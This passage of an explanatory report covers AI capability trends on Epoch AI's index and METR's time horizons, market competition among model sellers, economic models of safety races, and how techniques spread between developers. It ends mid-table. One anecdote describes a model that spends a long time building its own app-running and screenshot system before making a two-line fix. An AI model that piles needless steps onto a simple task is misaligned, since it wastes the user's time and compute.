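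According to a later update by Epoch AI, the best models without reasoning training gained 6 ECI points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024. At that release, the trend line for reasoning models was already almost five points above the line for other models, a jump equal to about nine months of progress at the old pace. That jump was tiny by the ten-year standard that AI Impacts applied to earlier technologies, and the lasting change was the faster rate of improvement.

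Epoch AI earlier estimated that the ECI accelerated by 90% in April 2024, five months before any reasoning model was on sale. It also found a 40% acceleration in the time horizon, dated to October. Reasoning could still have caused the change despite the April date, because a line with one bend can't show a sudden jump, and a sharp rise in September would tend to make the best-fitting bend earlier. The cause is still hard to isolate because firms began to train models to reason, expanded reinforcement learning and used more computing for each answer within the same few months. Any of these could have contributed.

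The market argument is consistent with a change of slope like this one but did not predict it. Competition was intense both before and after the change, and nothing in the argument explains why the pace more than doubled in the autumn of 2024.

### How release frequency can bend the line

Firms release frontier models far more often than they did in 2023, as Segreto's count showed, and this alone can make progress look faster.

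Suppose a laboratory improves its best internal model by a steady 12 points a year and releases it every January. Customers are up to date in January and almost 12 points behind by the end of December, so on average they are 6 points behind. If the laboratory then switches to monthly releases, the average gap falls to half a point. If the switch takes a year, customers see a gain of about 17.5 points in that year, after which the pace returns to 12. Someone who looked only at the released models would see a burst of progress, although the laboratory's work never sped up. The extra 5.5 points are a real gain for customers, but they would not recur the following year.

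Measurement error makes this worse. Each ECI score could be off by a few points, and the frontier consists of the highest scores. The best of ten noisy scores will usually be higher than the best of two, even if the models are equally good. Periods with many model releases also supply more data points, so an ordinary fit gives them more weight.

To check for these effects, Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways. The first used every model that set a record on release. The second used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, excluding the growing number of minor variants. The third used the best available score on each day, and the fourth drew straight lines between records so that ten small steps counted the same as one large one. The main conclusions held in all four, so extra releases are unlikely to explain the whole break, although release data cannot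 show what laboratories had but didn't release.

### Both trends in 2026

The reasoning line on the ECI has stayed close to straight. Thirteen models set records between September 2024 and June 2026, and none scored much more than two points from the fitted line. The last was Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5 on 9 June. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 followed in July and scored just below it. By mid-August the line had reached 164.5, which left the frontier two points, or about seven weeks, behind. GPT-5 Pro was at least as far below the line in October 2025, and the frontier recovered within about two months.

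The line reaches about 169 when extended to 3 December 2026, and Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for a record-setting model runs from 165 to 175. If the frontier were still below 165 on that date, that would be good evidence of a slowdown. Individual companies can change pace at other times. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reported METR's estimate for Anthropic's own index, with a warning that the cause is uncertain.

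The time horizon rose until it passed the range that METR could measure well. On the enlarged task set, it rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to about three and a half hours for GPT-5 in August and a little over five for Claude Opus 4.5 in November. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she went higher because growth might recently have sped up. Within weeks Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts already looked much too conservative.

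She also advised against taking the 12-hour estimate literally, since its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks were eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on just five of those. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which probably had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above that length. From then on, the old set of tasks could not show whether growth was speeding up or slowing down.

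METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities have continued to improve exponentially, but models are weaker at judgment than at coding. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

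The late-2026 evidence therefore supports continued exponential growth on work that a computer can check. It gives no comparable trend for judgment, because a few failures at one date don't show how fast models are improving. The level of capability also varies between kinds of work. METR found that time horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks.

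### A plateau that did not arrive

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid to data on 15 frontier models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises faster and faster until its inflection point, then slows towards a ceiling. On this fit, the inflection point was 6 June 2025, so growth had already begun to slow.

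A curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. METR's estimates at the time were 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The curve must therefore have been near 100 minutes in early June, which implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes, or a little over three hours.

Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the data, had an estimated horizon of 289 minutes on the same tasks, but the uncertainty was wide enough that its true horizon could still have been below the ceiling. Opus 4.6 is much harder to reconcile with the curve. METR had changed its tasks by then, which raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%. It's fair to raise the ceiling by the same percentage, to a little over five hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, and the lower end of its interval was around five. Mythos Preview's horizon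 was 16 hours or more, at least three times the ceiling, so the fitted plateau was wrong.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, in which a system's horizon is the product of two sigmoids, one for its basic ability and one for reasoning. As the first levels off, growth in the second can keep the product rising quickly until the last component passes its inflection point. They put that point at 6 June 2026 for reasoning. This model stayed close to METR's seven-month exponential until July 2026, so it too predicted a horizon far below 12 hours for February. It is harder to rule out because a third breakthrough could always add another sigmoid. The record so far can't disprove its main claim, which is that exponential growth stops if breakthroughs stop.

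The sigmoid's average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But the sigmoid minimised errors in minutes, which gives the most weight to the few recent models with long horizons, while METR's exponential minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was unfair and that they had tested their curves on the same models they used to fit them. They presented the plateau as a plausible alternative and did not claim to have refuted METR.

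METR rejected such curves because the early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential. When the data show no slowdown, tiny differences between a few points can move the estimated ceiling enormously. Confident forecasts of faster growth have the same weakness. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four shapes to the task results, including a saturating curve, and found that they matched the existing data equally well but gave different forecasts. A straight line on a logarithmic scale reached a horizon of 125 years between mid-2031 and late 2033, while a quadratic curve could reach it as early as July 2028. Results from new models can rule out a particular ceiling, as they did here, without showing which of the remaining curves is right.

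### Are the steps on these scales equal?

Asking whether progress is linear makes sense only on a scale whose steps are equal, like degrees Celsius, where going from 10 to 20 is the same rise in temperature as going from 20 to 30. Nobody has shown that any measure of AI capability has this property. Two recent advances in AI show how much the answer depends on the choice of scale.

| Step | Time horizon in minutes | Time horizon in doublings | ECI points |
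|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 (32 months) | +316 | 6.5 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 (under 3 months) | about +400 | 1.2 | 5 |

The minor update from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 added more minutes to the time horizon than all the progress from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, but it was about a fifth as large in doublings or ECI points. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, but exponential growth always produces comparisons like this if people treat minutes as units of capability. The table also shows that each doubling of the time horizon goes with roughly four ECI points, so the steady climb on the ECI chart and the accelerating curve on the time horizon chart are nearly the same picture with different vertical axes.

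*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) shows that using the logarithm does not solve the problem. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time the task takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. They found that difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and rose roughly in a straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their model also predicted results that were not used to fit it better than METR's approach did.

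The finding probably explains part of the apparent acceleration in 2024, because the frontier crossed most of the easy part of the scale in that period. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 6 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour nine months later. The choice of tasks can't explain the growth that followed, which occurred on a part of the scale where the relationship is close to straight. The horizon rose from one hour in February 2025 to about 12 hours a year later, doubling roughly every 97 days. Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential growth itself.

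The spacing between ECI scores depends on the logistic function in the index's formula, which is a convention. A different S-shaped curve might fit the benchmark scores about as well and keep the models in almost the same order, but space them differently. Benchmarks also change along with the models. Around 2024, researchers introduced many tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models do best. If those tests spread strong models further apart than the old ones did, the index could rise faster even if the models were improving at the same pace as before. The slope α is meant to correct for this, but it works only if every benchmark's scores follow the same S shape.

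METR's collection also combines a set of very short tasks with longer ones from a different source. The ECI and the time horizon may therefore agree about 2024 partly because they share this flaw. WeirdML is a single test and shows no break, as expected if this objection is right. The lack of tools and the shortage of early data could also explain that result.

Even if it is unclear what the distance between two scores means, a model that scores well above another on a broad set of tests is very probably better at that kind of work. Forecasts of future scores on the same scale can also still hold, since they only need the scores to keep behaving as they have. A smooth change of scale can turn a straight line into a curve but can't remove a sharp corner, so a sudden break in the trend would still appear after the change. Such a break doesn't prove that the models' rate of improvement suddenly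 changed, since a change in the tests can also produce one.

The ECI doesn't support claims about how much AI capability has improved. It rose 2.3 times as fast after September 2024 as before, but that doesn't mean AI improved 2.3 times as fast. The straight line since then also doesn't show that customers received equal improvements each year. Whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the scale used to measure it.

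Measuring the gaps between models in months partly avoids the problem that points may not be equal, because months are equal and the comparison requires only the models' ranking and dates. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and the first model without reasoning training to pass that score was GPT-4.5, five and a half months later. No model without reasoning training reached the 142.7 that the full o1 scored in December 2024.

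## How strongly do customers and rivals push firms to release better models?

Models have improved quickly on tests, and customers on one large marketplace clearly reward the firms that improve them. A leading model there typically loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks and 96% of it within a year, mostly to newer models from other companies. There is much less evidence on whether more competitors would speed up progress further, and economic models give conflicting answers on whether the present pace is too slow or too fast.

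### How quickly a leading model loses its market

The marketplace, OpenRouter, sells access to models from almost every major developer. A customer's software specifies a model by name, and the customer pays the developer's listed price per token plus a small fee. Switching to another model means changing that name. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reconstructs weekly sales from OpenRouter's public rankings, mostly using archived copies of its web pages. The data cover 358 model versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026, when weekly traffic grew from 12 billion tokens to 164 trillion.

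A model version is a fixed set of weights sold under one name. It doesn't wear out, and developers rarely change its price. So if a version loses market share, it's probably because customers have found something better.

Zhang and colleagues counted a version as frontier if its capability at launch was in the top tenth of the versions then on sale. They measured its decline from four weeks after its first traffic, to give customers time to adopt it. The median frontier version lost half its revenue share in the next 12 weeks and three quarters in 20 weeks, and had about 4% of its initial share left after a year. GPT-4o, for example, rose to 18% of the revenue on OpenRouter and was below 1% a year after its launch.

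A version can lose nearly all of its share without losing much revenue, because the market is growing so fast. Suppose a version holds 10% of a $10 million market and so earns $1 million. If its share drops to 0.8% while the market grows to $120 million, it still earns $960,000. Among the 28 frontier versions still selling after a year, the median share of tokens fell by 91% while the market's revenue grew about twelvefold, and the median version earned only 8% less. But OpenRouter's revenue grew faster than that of the largest AI developers. In a market growing at the developers' pace, the same version would have lost 67% to 78% of its revenue. The fall in share is the better measure of competitive pressure because it compares the version with what customers could buy instead.

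These customers also switch more readily than most. OpenRouter attracts software developers who want to be free to change models, and its largest users are coding tools and other agents. Testing a new model and adapting software to it takes work, but for a coding agent that processes trillions of tokens a week, the gains can outweigh that work within weeks. The data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts, which probably switch more slowly, and AI firms' own consumer apps, where the firm usually moves everyone to the new model on the day of release.

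### Who takes the lost revenue?

Zhang and colleagues attribute about four fifths of a frontier version's decline to newer versions from rival firms. The developer's own newer versions accounted for 10% to 14%, and price changes had almost no effect.

Rivals release models so often that a simple before-and-after comparison can't show how much each release affects an older version's share. Each of four leading versions that the researchers followed faced 48 to 74 comparable rival releases. An older version's share fell by about 23% on average in the four weeks after such a release, compared with about 21% in the few four-week periods without one. On its own, that small difference would suggest that a rival's release hardly matters.

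The researchers instead followed a group of versions that were at least 26 weeks old and had not changed in price. If these versions appeal to customers as much as they did before, any fall in their combined share measures how much the alternatives have improved. The researchers then divided each version's loss among the products that had gained. The result depends on which versions the group includes. With a minimum age of 12 to 45 weeks, 76% to 90% of the loss went to rivals. With a minimum of 52 weeks, the figure fell to 53%, although few versions that old existed in the early data.

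A developer's own new models may also matter more than the basic estimate suggests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held more than 80% of OpenRouter's paid revenue in early 2025, but it lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of Anthropic releasing the next Sonnet model. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) had already found that Anthropic's Sonnet models seemed to be substitutes for one another but not for other companies' models. When Zhang and colleagues allowed for such loyalty to a developer, its own newer versions accounted for about a third of the decline and rivals' versions for 79%. The two add up to more than 100% because other changes helped the old version. Rivals remain the main cause in nearly every version of the calculation, but the exact proportion is uncertain.

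### What better performance is worth to a seller

To explain why customers leave, Zhang and colleagues modeled each customer's choice as a comparison of capability and price, with a random element because different products suit different customers. In a simplified form that leaves out features such as speed, version *i* has an attraction

*Aᵢ* = exp(θ*kᵢ* − λ ln *pᵢ*)

and its market share is its attraction divided by the total for all the options:

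*sᵢ* = *Aᵢ* / (*A₀* + *A₁* + *A₂* + …)

Here *kᵢ* is a model's capability, measured in standard deviations across the models on sale, and *pᵢ* is its price. The constants θ and λ measure how strongly customers respond to capability and to price. *A₀* stands for the alternatives outside the main group of paid models, such as free versions and small models without benchmark scores.

The researchers estimated θ at 2.74, so an extra standard deviation of capability multiplies a version's attraction by exp(2.74), or about 15. Leads are usually much smaller than a standard deviation. The frontier gained a tenth of one about every five weeks, and a lead of that size makes a version about 32% more attractive. With λ at 0.69, a seller would have to cut its price by about a third to get the same effect. The estimate of λ is weaker than that of θ, and other methods put λ as high as about 2, which would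 reduce the equivalent price cut to 13%. On either estimate of λ, a lead of a few weeks helps a seller as much as a substantial price cut.

A version's own attraction stays the same after release while the alternatives become more attractive. If the alternatives all improve by *g* standard deviations a year and prices don't change, the version loses share at the rate

θ(1 − *sᵢ*)*g*

The factor 1 − *sᵢ* is the part of the market that belongs to other products. The frontier rose by 1.03 standard deviations a year, and a frontier version held an average of 1.6% of the market in its first year, so the rate is

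2.74 × (1 − 0.016) × 1.03 = 2.78

This rate is on a natural-logarithm scale, so after a year the version keeps exp(−2.78), or about 6%, of its original share. The researchers also estimated the rate by accounting for who gained share, without using θ or *g*, and got 2.56, which leaves about 8%. The two estimates are close even though the methods are very different, but both use the same marketplace.

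The same formula can be applied to a whole company. A leading developer held about 27% of the market across all its versions. If it stopped releasing models while its competitors continued, it would keep about 13% of that share after a year. If all the companies that sell closed models stopped together, each would keep about 59% of its share, because models with downloadable weights would continue to improve.

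The pressure on each company therefore depends on how fast the others improve their models. If the frontier advanced half as fast, old versions would lose share half as fast and firms would have less reason to replace them. The formula takes *g* as given, so it explains why a firm has to keep up but not why the whole industry advances at its current rate.

### Prices fall because new models arrive

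Zhang and colleagues also estimated how the price of a token changes when capability, speed and other measured features stay the same. This quality-adjusted price fell by 71% a year, halving in less than seven months.

Competition lowers prices mainly through new models that offer more for the money, and only rarely through price cuts on models already on sale. Among versions that stayed on the market, prices fell by an average of 14% a year. When weighted by usage, the average price instead rose by about 11%, because Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash both became more expensive after low launch prices.

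Customers mostly used falling prices to buy better models. The average price they paid per token fell by only 17% a year, far less than the price of any fixed level of quality. Part of the difference reflects a change in who was buying, as coding agents became more important. A lower price per token also doesn't guarantee a smaller bill, because requests can get longer. The average request from a coding agent grew from 41,000 tokens in March 2026 to 118,000 in October.

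### Are models already good enough?

This pressure should fade if better models stop being more useful to customers. Raffel compares language models with passenger aircraft. When Boeing developed the 747 in the 1960s, aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, and supersonic travel looked like the next step. Airliners today still largely resemble the 747, because crossing the Atlantic in half the time was not worth the extra cost and inconvenience.

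Raffel suspects that a good-enough model could be much smaller than today's frontier models. In one example, a programmer asked Anthropic's Fable to fix a small visual fault in an app. Fable spent a long time building its own system for running the app and taking screenshots, then fixed the fault by changing two lines of code. Raffel thinks a weaker model with suitable tools would have done the job better.

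OpenRouter sorts requests by use, so its data allow a partial test. Where models are already good enough for a use, customers should have little reason to switch from an old version to a more capable one.

| Use | Share of classified tokens | Time for a frontier version to lose half its share | Response to capability (θ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 50.7% | 9 weeks | 3.03 |
| Technology | 21.7% | 14 weeks | 2.06 |
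| Role-play | 9.7% | 29 weeks | 2.23 |
| Finance | 2.5% | 19 weeks | 2.20 |
| Translation | 0.9% | No decline | 1.83 |
| Health | 0.8% | 38 weeks | 1.59 |
| Trivia | 0.1% | 37 weeks | 0.54 |

Programming has not reached that point. In 2026 the model versions used for programming were nine weeks old on average, and versions more than a year old handled only 0.2% of the tokens. In translation the average age was 25 weeks, and versions more than a year old handled 12% of the tokens.

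Translation therefore looks like the strongest support for Raffel, but the estimates in the table's last column complicate this. They mostly predate the summer of 2025, and at that time translation customers still had a marked preference for more capable models. The decay formula predicted that a frontier version would lose half its translation share in about 22 weeks. Zhang and colleagues think their measure missed the decline because translation customers keep adopting a version for most of its first year, so early growth hides later losses. When they measured from each version's peak instead, its translation share did fall, at about a third of the predicted rate. Measured the same way, role-play share fell faster than predicted, which weakens the case that role-play users are satisfied with old models.

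Slow switching in these data also doesn't show whether customers are satisfied. A translation business may keep an old model because it is good enough or because checking a new one in twenty languages is expensive. Fast turnover alone doesn't prove that customers want better performance, since a customer who needs no more capability may still leave a frontier version for a new one that does the same work for less. The estimates of θ are more useful here because they hold price constant. The estimate for trivia is the lowest and is not clearly different from zero, so most models may already be good enough for simple questions of fact.

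Across all of OpenRouter, the response to capability fell from 3.19 before May 2025 to 2.56 afterwards. The researchers treat the fall as real, although the earlier figure has a standard error of 0.68, which is larger than the change. They tentatively suggest that the response fell because most traffic now goes to a few top models that differ little from one another. So far Raffel's idea fits some small uses, but half of OpenRouter's traffic still goes to work where customers quickly abandon older models.

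### When do firms release a new model?

Even after a firm has improved a model, releasing it costs money, because the firm has to evaluate the new version, do safety work and set up servers. A very small improvement would not attract enough customers to pay for this, so the firm releases several together. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a higher fixed cost makes firms wait longer and then release a bigger improvement.

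Rivals also affect when firms release models. Suppose a firm holds 27% of the market when it is level with its main competitors. Its share rises to 46% if it moves 0.3 standard deviations ahead and drops to 14% if it falls the same distance behind. If it spends half its time in each position, it averages 30%, more than if it always stayed level, and it can save money by releasing less often. Firms in the model therefore prefer to jump ahead or fall back rather than keep pace.

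In a game that models this incentive, two identical firms decide each month whether to release a version that matches the latest research or keep selling the old one. The results depend heavily on the cost of a release.

| Cost of a release, as a share of the market's annual revenue | Releases per firm per year | Typical wait after a rival's release | Changes of leader per year |
|---|---|---|---|
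| 0.4% | 6 | 1 month | 12 |
| 0.6% to 0.8% | 4 | 2 months | 8 |
| 4% | 1.5 | 6 months | 3 |
| 6% | 1.2 | 5 months | 2.4 |

The two firms never release in the same month. At costs between 1% and 3%, the game has no stable solution of the kind the researchers looked for, because each firm's best plan keeps changing in response to the other's.

Cheaper releases make progress look smoother to customers. In the game, the research frontier advances by 1.06 standard deviations a year whatever the firms do. When a release costs 0.6%, the firms together release eight versions a year, and a customer who always takes the newest one gains an average of 0.13 standard deviations each time. At 6%, improvements come 2.4 times a year and average 0.44 standard deviations. The yearly gain is the same in both cases. If release costs have fallen relative to revenue, that could be one reason firms now release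 models so often, but it would not explain faster research.

The game matches some of the behavior on OpenRouter. When releases cost little, its firms ship four to six versions a year, about as often as the leading developers do. But two equal firms in the game keep trading the lead, whereas Anthropic had the highest revenue on OpenRouter in 106 of 116 weeks. Anthropic's typical frontier release also came one week after a rival's, much sooner than in the game. A reputation or a loyal group of customers, which the game's identical firms don't have, might help a real company stay ahead.

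Firms can afford this race partly because the knowledge behind a model outlasts the model. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a frontier version would need annualized revenue of roughly $0.3 billion to $3 billion within a month of launch to recover the cost of its own training run, and few products start that well. But data, methods and pretrained models carry over into later versions. When a release put a developer ahead of the other leaders, the developer's lead in capability shrank by about 40% to 50% over the following year, far more slowly than that version's share fell.

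### Do more rivals mean faster progress?

Firms have to respond to rivals, but adding another rival wouldn't necessarily make progress faster. Economists have argued about this since 1942, when Joseph Schumpeter linked innovation to concentrated markets, where large firms have the profits to pay for research. Kenneth Arrow argued the opposite in 1962. A monopolist that already earns $100 million from a product gains only $20 million by replacing it with one that earns $120 million. A newcomer with the same invention has more to gain because it has no old profits to lose.

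Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, found evidence that both could be right at different levels of competition. They compared competition in British industries with the US patents their firms obtained. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell, forming an upside-down U.

Their explanation depends on how close the firms are to one another. When two firms are level, tougher competition cuts the profit each can make by staying level, so both try harder to get ahead. When a firm is far behind, tougher competition cuts the profit it could expect after catching up, so it may stop trying. Aghion and colleagues also predicted that more competition would leave fewer industries with level firms. When competition is intense, discouraged followers would therefore become common enough to slow innovation.

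The leading AI developers are close in capability, so competition encourages them to put in more effort. It may discourage smaller developers. But the evidence for this pattern comes from patents, which measure innovation only indirectly, and we can't tell from a pattern across British industries how many firms would be best for AI.

The rivalry between Intel and AMD is a closer comparison, because tests measure chip performance directly. In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, Goettler and Gordon (2011) used prices, sales and performance from 1993 to 2004 to estimate what customers wanted and how effectively each firm innovated. They then simulated the industry without AMD and found that Intel would have innovated 4.2% faster, but prices would have been 50% higher and consumers $12 billion a year worse off.

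In that simulation, Intel competed mainly with the processors it had already sold. A processor lasts for years, and 82% of computer purchases in 2004 were replacements. To sell another chip, Intel had to make one good enough that people would replace the one they had. Without AMD, each upgrade earned Intel more, so it had a stronger reason to innovate. Goettler and Gordon found that the result would reverse if new customers arrived fast enough, because upgrades would then matter less.

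Unlike chip buyers, most AI customers pay for each use and own nothing that a new model has to replace, and the number of customers is growing quickly. Intel's reason for innovating faster without a rival, the need to sell upgrades to people who already owned its chips, therefore mostly doesn't apply to AI developers, so competition is more likely to speed up AI than it was to speed up chips. Downloadable models are an exception, since a customer can keep using one for years.

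The effect of competition on innovation also depends on how much of the market a rival can sell to and how much followers can learn from the leader. In Goettler and Gordon's simulations, innovation peaked when AMD could not sell to half the market, and was lower with either no competition or full competition. Two firms innovated faster than a monopoly when followers could learn a moderate amount from the leader, but more slowly when followers could learn nothing or a great deal.

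The size of the effect may matter more than its direction. Removing Intel's only serious competitor changed the pace of innovation by just 4.2%, in an industry where performance doubled about every seven quarters. If AI is similar, the number of firms will affect the pace less than the technology and the money available to develop it. Chips also improved unevenly under competition. The best processors improved by more than 20% in nearly a fifth of quarters and not at all in more than a fifth.

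### Too little innovation or too much speed?

A faster pace isn't automatically better for society. Part of what a firm earns from a better model is only revenue taken from rivals, which economists call business stealing. This gives firms a reason to invest too much. But customers gain more from a better model than they pay for it. Firms don't receive this extra benefit, called a spillover, which gives them a reason to invest too little.

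With prices set as their model predicts, Zhang and colleagues estimate that rivals lose $74 in profit for each $100 of benefit that customers receive without paying for it. Rivals lose less than customers gain because some customers switch from free or open alternatives, so no rival loses profit on them. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a small improvement in capability is worth 17% more to society than to the firm that makes it, so firms invest too little.

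Their release game gives the same result. At a release cost of 0.6%, competing firms each release four versions a year. A cartel would release three, while the best number for firms and customers together is between six and twelve, depending on how customers respond to price. Under other assumptions about prices and profit margins, business stealing ranges from 15% to 89% of the spillover. This changes the size of the shortfall, but competing firms still release fewer versions than would be best.

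This calculation counts profits, customers' benefits and the cost of computing. It leaves out any harm a faster pace causes to others that neither the firm nor its customers pay for, and including that harm could reverse the result. On the main estimate, every $100 of spillover leaves a net benefit of $26 after business stealing, so firms are moving too fast if the unpaid harm exceeds $26 per $100 of spillover. Across the wider range of estimates, that threshold ranges from $11 to $85.

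Some harm of this kind does exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI-made intimate images, which hurt people who had no part in the sale. It also points out that a firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful competitor. That loss could be large on OpenRouter, where a five-week lead can make a model 32% more attractive. Too little innovation and too much risk are both market failures, in which firms and customers who follow their own interests miss worthwhile gains or cause harm that nobody pays for. The same industry could suffer from both if it spent too little on useful improvements and too little on making them safe.

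Several economic models from 2026 focus on the harm competition can do. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Adding firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

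*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares three competing laboratories with three that follow a common rule. A catastrophe at any one of them would destroy the future profits of all three, but each counts only its own loss when deciding how fast to go. The competing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The laboratories following the common rule take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 4%.

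Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the rivalry so that the laboratories would choose that speed. The results therefore don't forecast how fast real firms will race, but they do show that concern for their own future profits need not stop firms from racing that fast. The common rule maximizes the laboratories' joint payoff and leaves out the benefits to customers that drive Zhang and colleagues' result. Each study omits the main factor the other counts, so both can be right about the incentives they describe. Whether they conflict on policy depends on how much extra danger a faster pace creates, which neither study measures.

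Competition can also make firms more cautious. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) presents a model in which a firm that releases first wins more customers, but a firm that waits can learn from its rival's release whether the technology is safe. At a moderate level of risk, firms release too early. At a higher level, each may wait for the other to go first, even when both would do better by releasing. If the risk is high enough, neither releases at first, which is also what they would choose if they cooperated.

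In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found that two firms can slow down without an agreement. In their model, danger rises as the leading firm's capability moves further beyond what safety research can handle, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Both firms race when the danger is low, but when it is high, the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up, because it has too much to lose. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

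People may not behave as calmly as the firms in these models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind made volunteers in a two-player race more likely to make unsafe choices. A simple game is weak evidence about large companies, but the result suggests a danger in any arrangement that relies on the follower staying patient.

Restraint is also harder when firms can't see what their rivals are doing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm whose internal progress stays hidden until release can build up a lead before its competitor can respond. The longer the delay between development and release, the more tempting it is to break an unspoken agreement to hold back.

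## How quickly do cheap improvements spread among AI developers?

When one AI developer shows that a cheap improvement works, the other leading developers can start selling a version of it within about six months. They may take much longer to get as much out of it as the first developer did. Both delays matter to the argument for steady progress.

An improvement is cheap if its cost is small compared with its gain. For example, a method that costs $1 million to develop is cheap if it improves a product as much as $50 million of extra computing would. Discovery is when somebody finds that the method works, first use is when a developer puts it in a product, and general use is when most of the leading products have it. Outsiders can date first use to the day and general use to within a few months, but they can rarely date discovery because it usually happens inside a company.

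### How ideas get from one developer to another

Improvements spread most simply through published papers. DeepSeek and Moonshot describe their methods in detail, and *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists at least ten techniques from the papers on DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2. One saves memory by compressing what the model stores about the text so far. Another divides parts of the model into hundreds of small "experts" and runs only a few of them for each token.

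Each developer has to test a published method again on its own models, because good results in a paper don't guarantee that the method will work elsewhere. Keller Jordan, who helped invent a training method called Muon, has said he sees no relationship between publishing good-looking results for such a method and whether it works.

Products reveal more about how well a method works than about the method itself. OpenAI's launch charts for o1 showed competitors that more reinforcement learning kept raising the scores, although OpenAI did not explain how it had trained the model. Knowing that something works helps a research manager a great deal in deciding what to fund.

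Knowledge also spreads when staff move between developers. An engineer who joins a competitor can't legally take the code but will remember which experiments failed. California, home to most of the leading American developers, generally doesn't enforce contracts that stop people from working for a rival. How much know-how spreads this way is hard to measure.

Developers who release a model's weights let others download the finished model, but they usually keep the training data private. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases, and none included the data recipe that the usual definition of open source requires.

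A developer can also learn from a competitor's model by distillation, which means sending that model many questions and training another model on the answers. DeepSeek R1 made this easier because, unusually for early 2025, it showed the reasoning that led to each answer. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, treats the cost and effectiveness of distillation as unresolved.

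Firms try to stop their improvements from spreading to competitors. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic would have little reason to hide these details if competitors couldn't use them.

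### An open test: the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips, and anyone can see who used which idea and when. The model has about 124 million parameters, like the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Contestants train it on FineWeb, a public collection of web text.

Timing stops when the model's loss on text it has not seen falls to 3.28. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 3.28 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among e³·²⁸, or roughly 27, equally likely tokens.

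The first entry, in May 2024, took 45 minutes. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, which is 31 times faster. On average, each record was about 4% shorter than the one before.

Every record has a description, and nearly all have code. In April 2026, METR used the descriptions and code to classify all 77 records, with help from an AI coding tool.

| Origin of the idea | Example | Combined speedup |
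|---|---|---|
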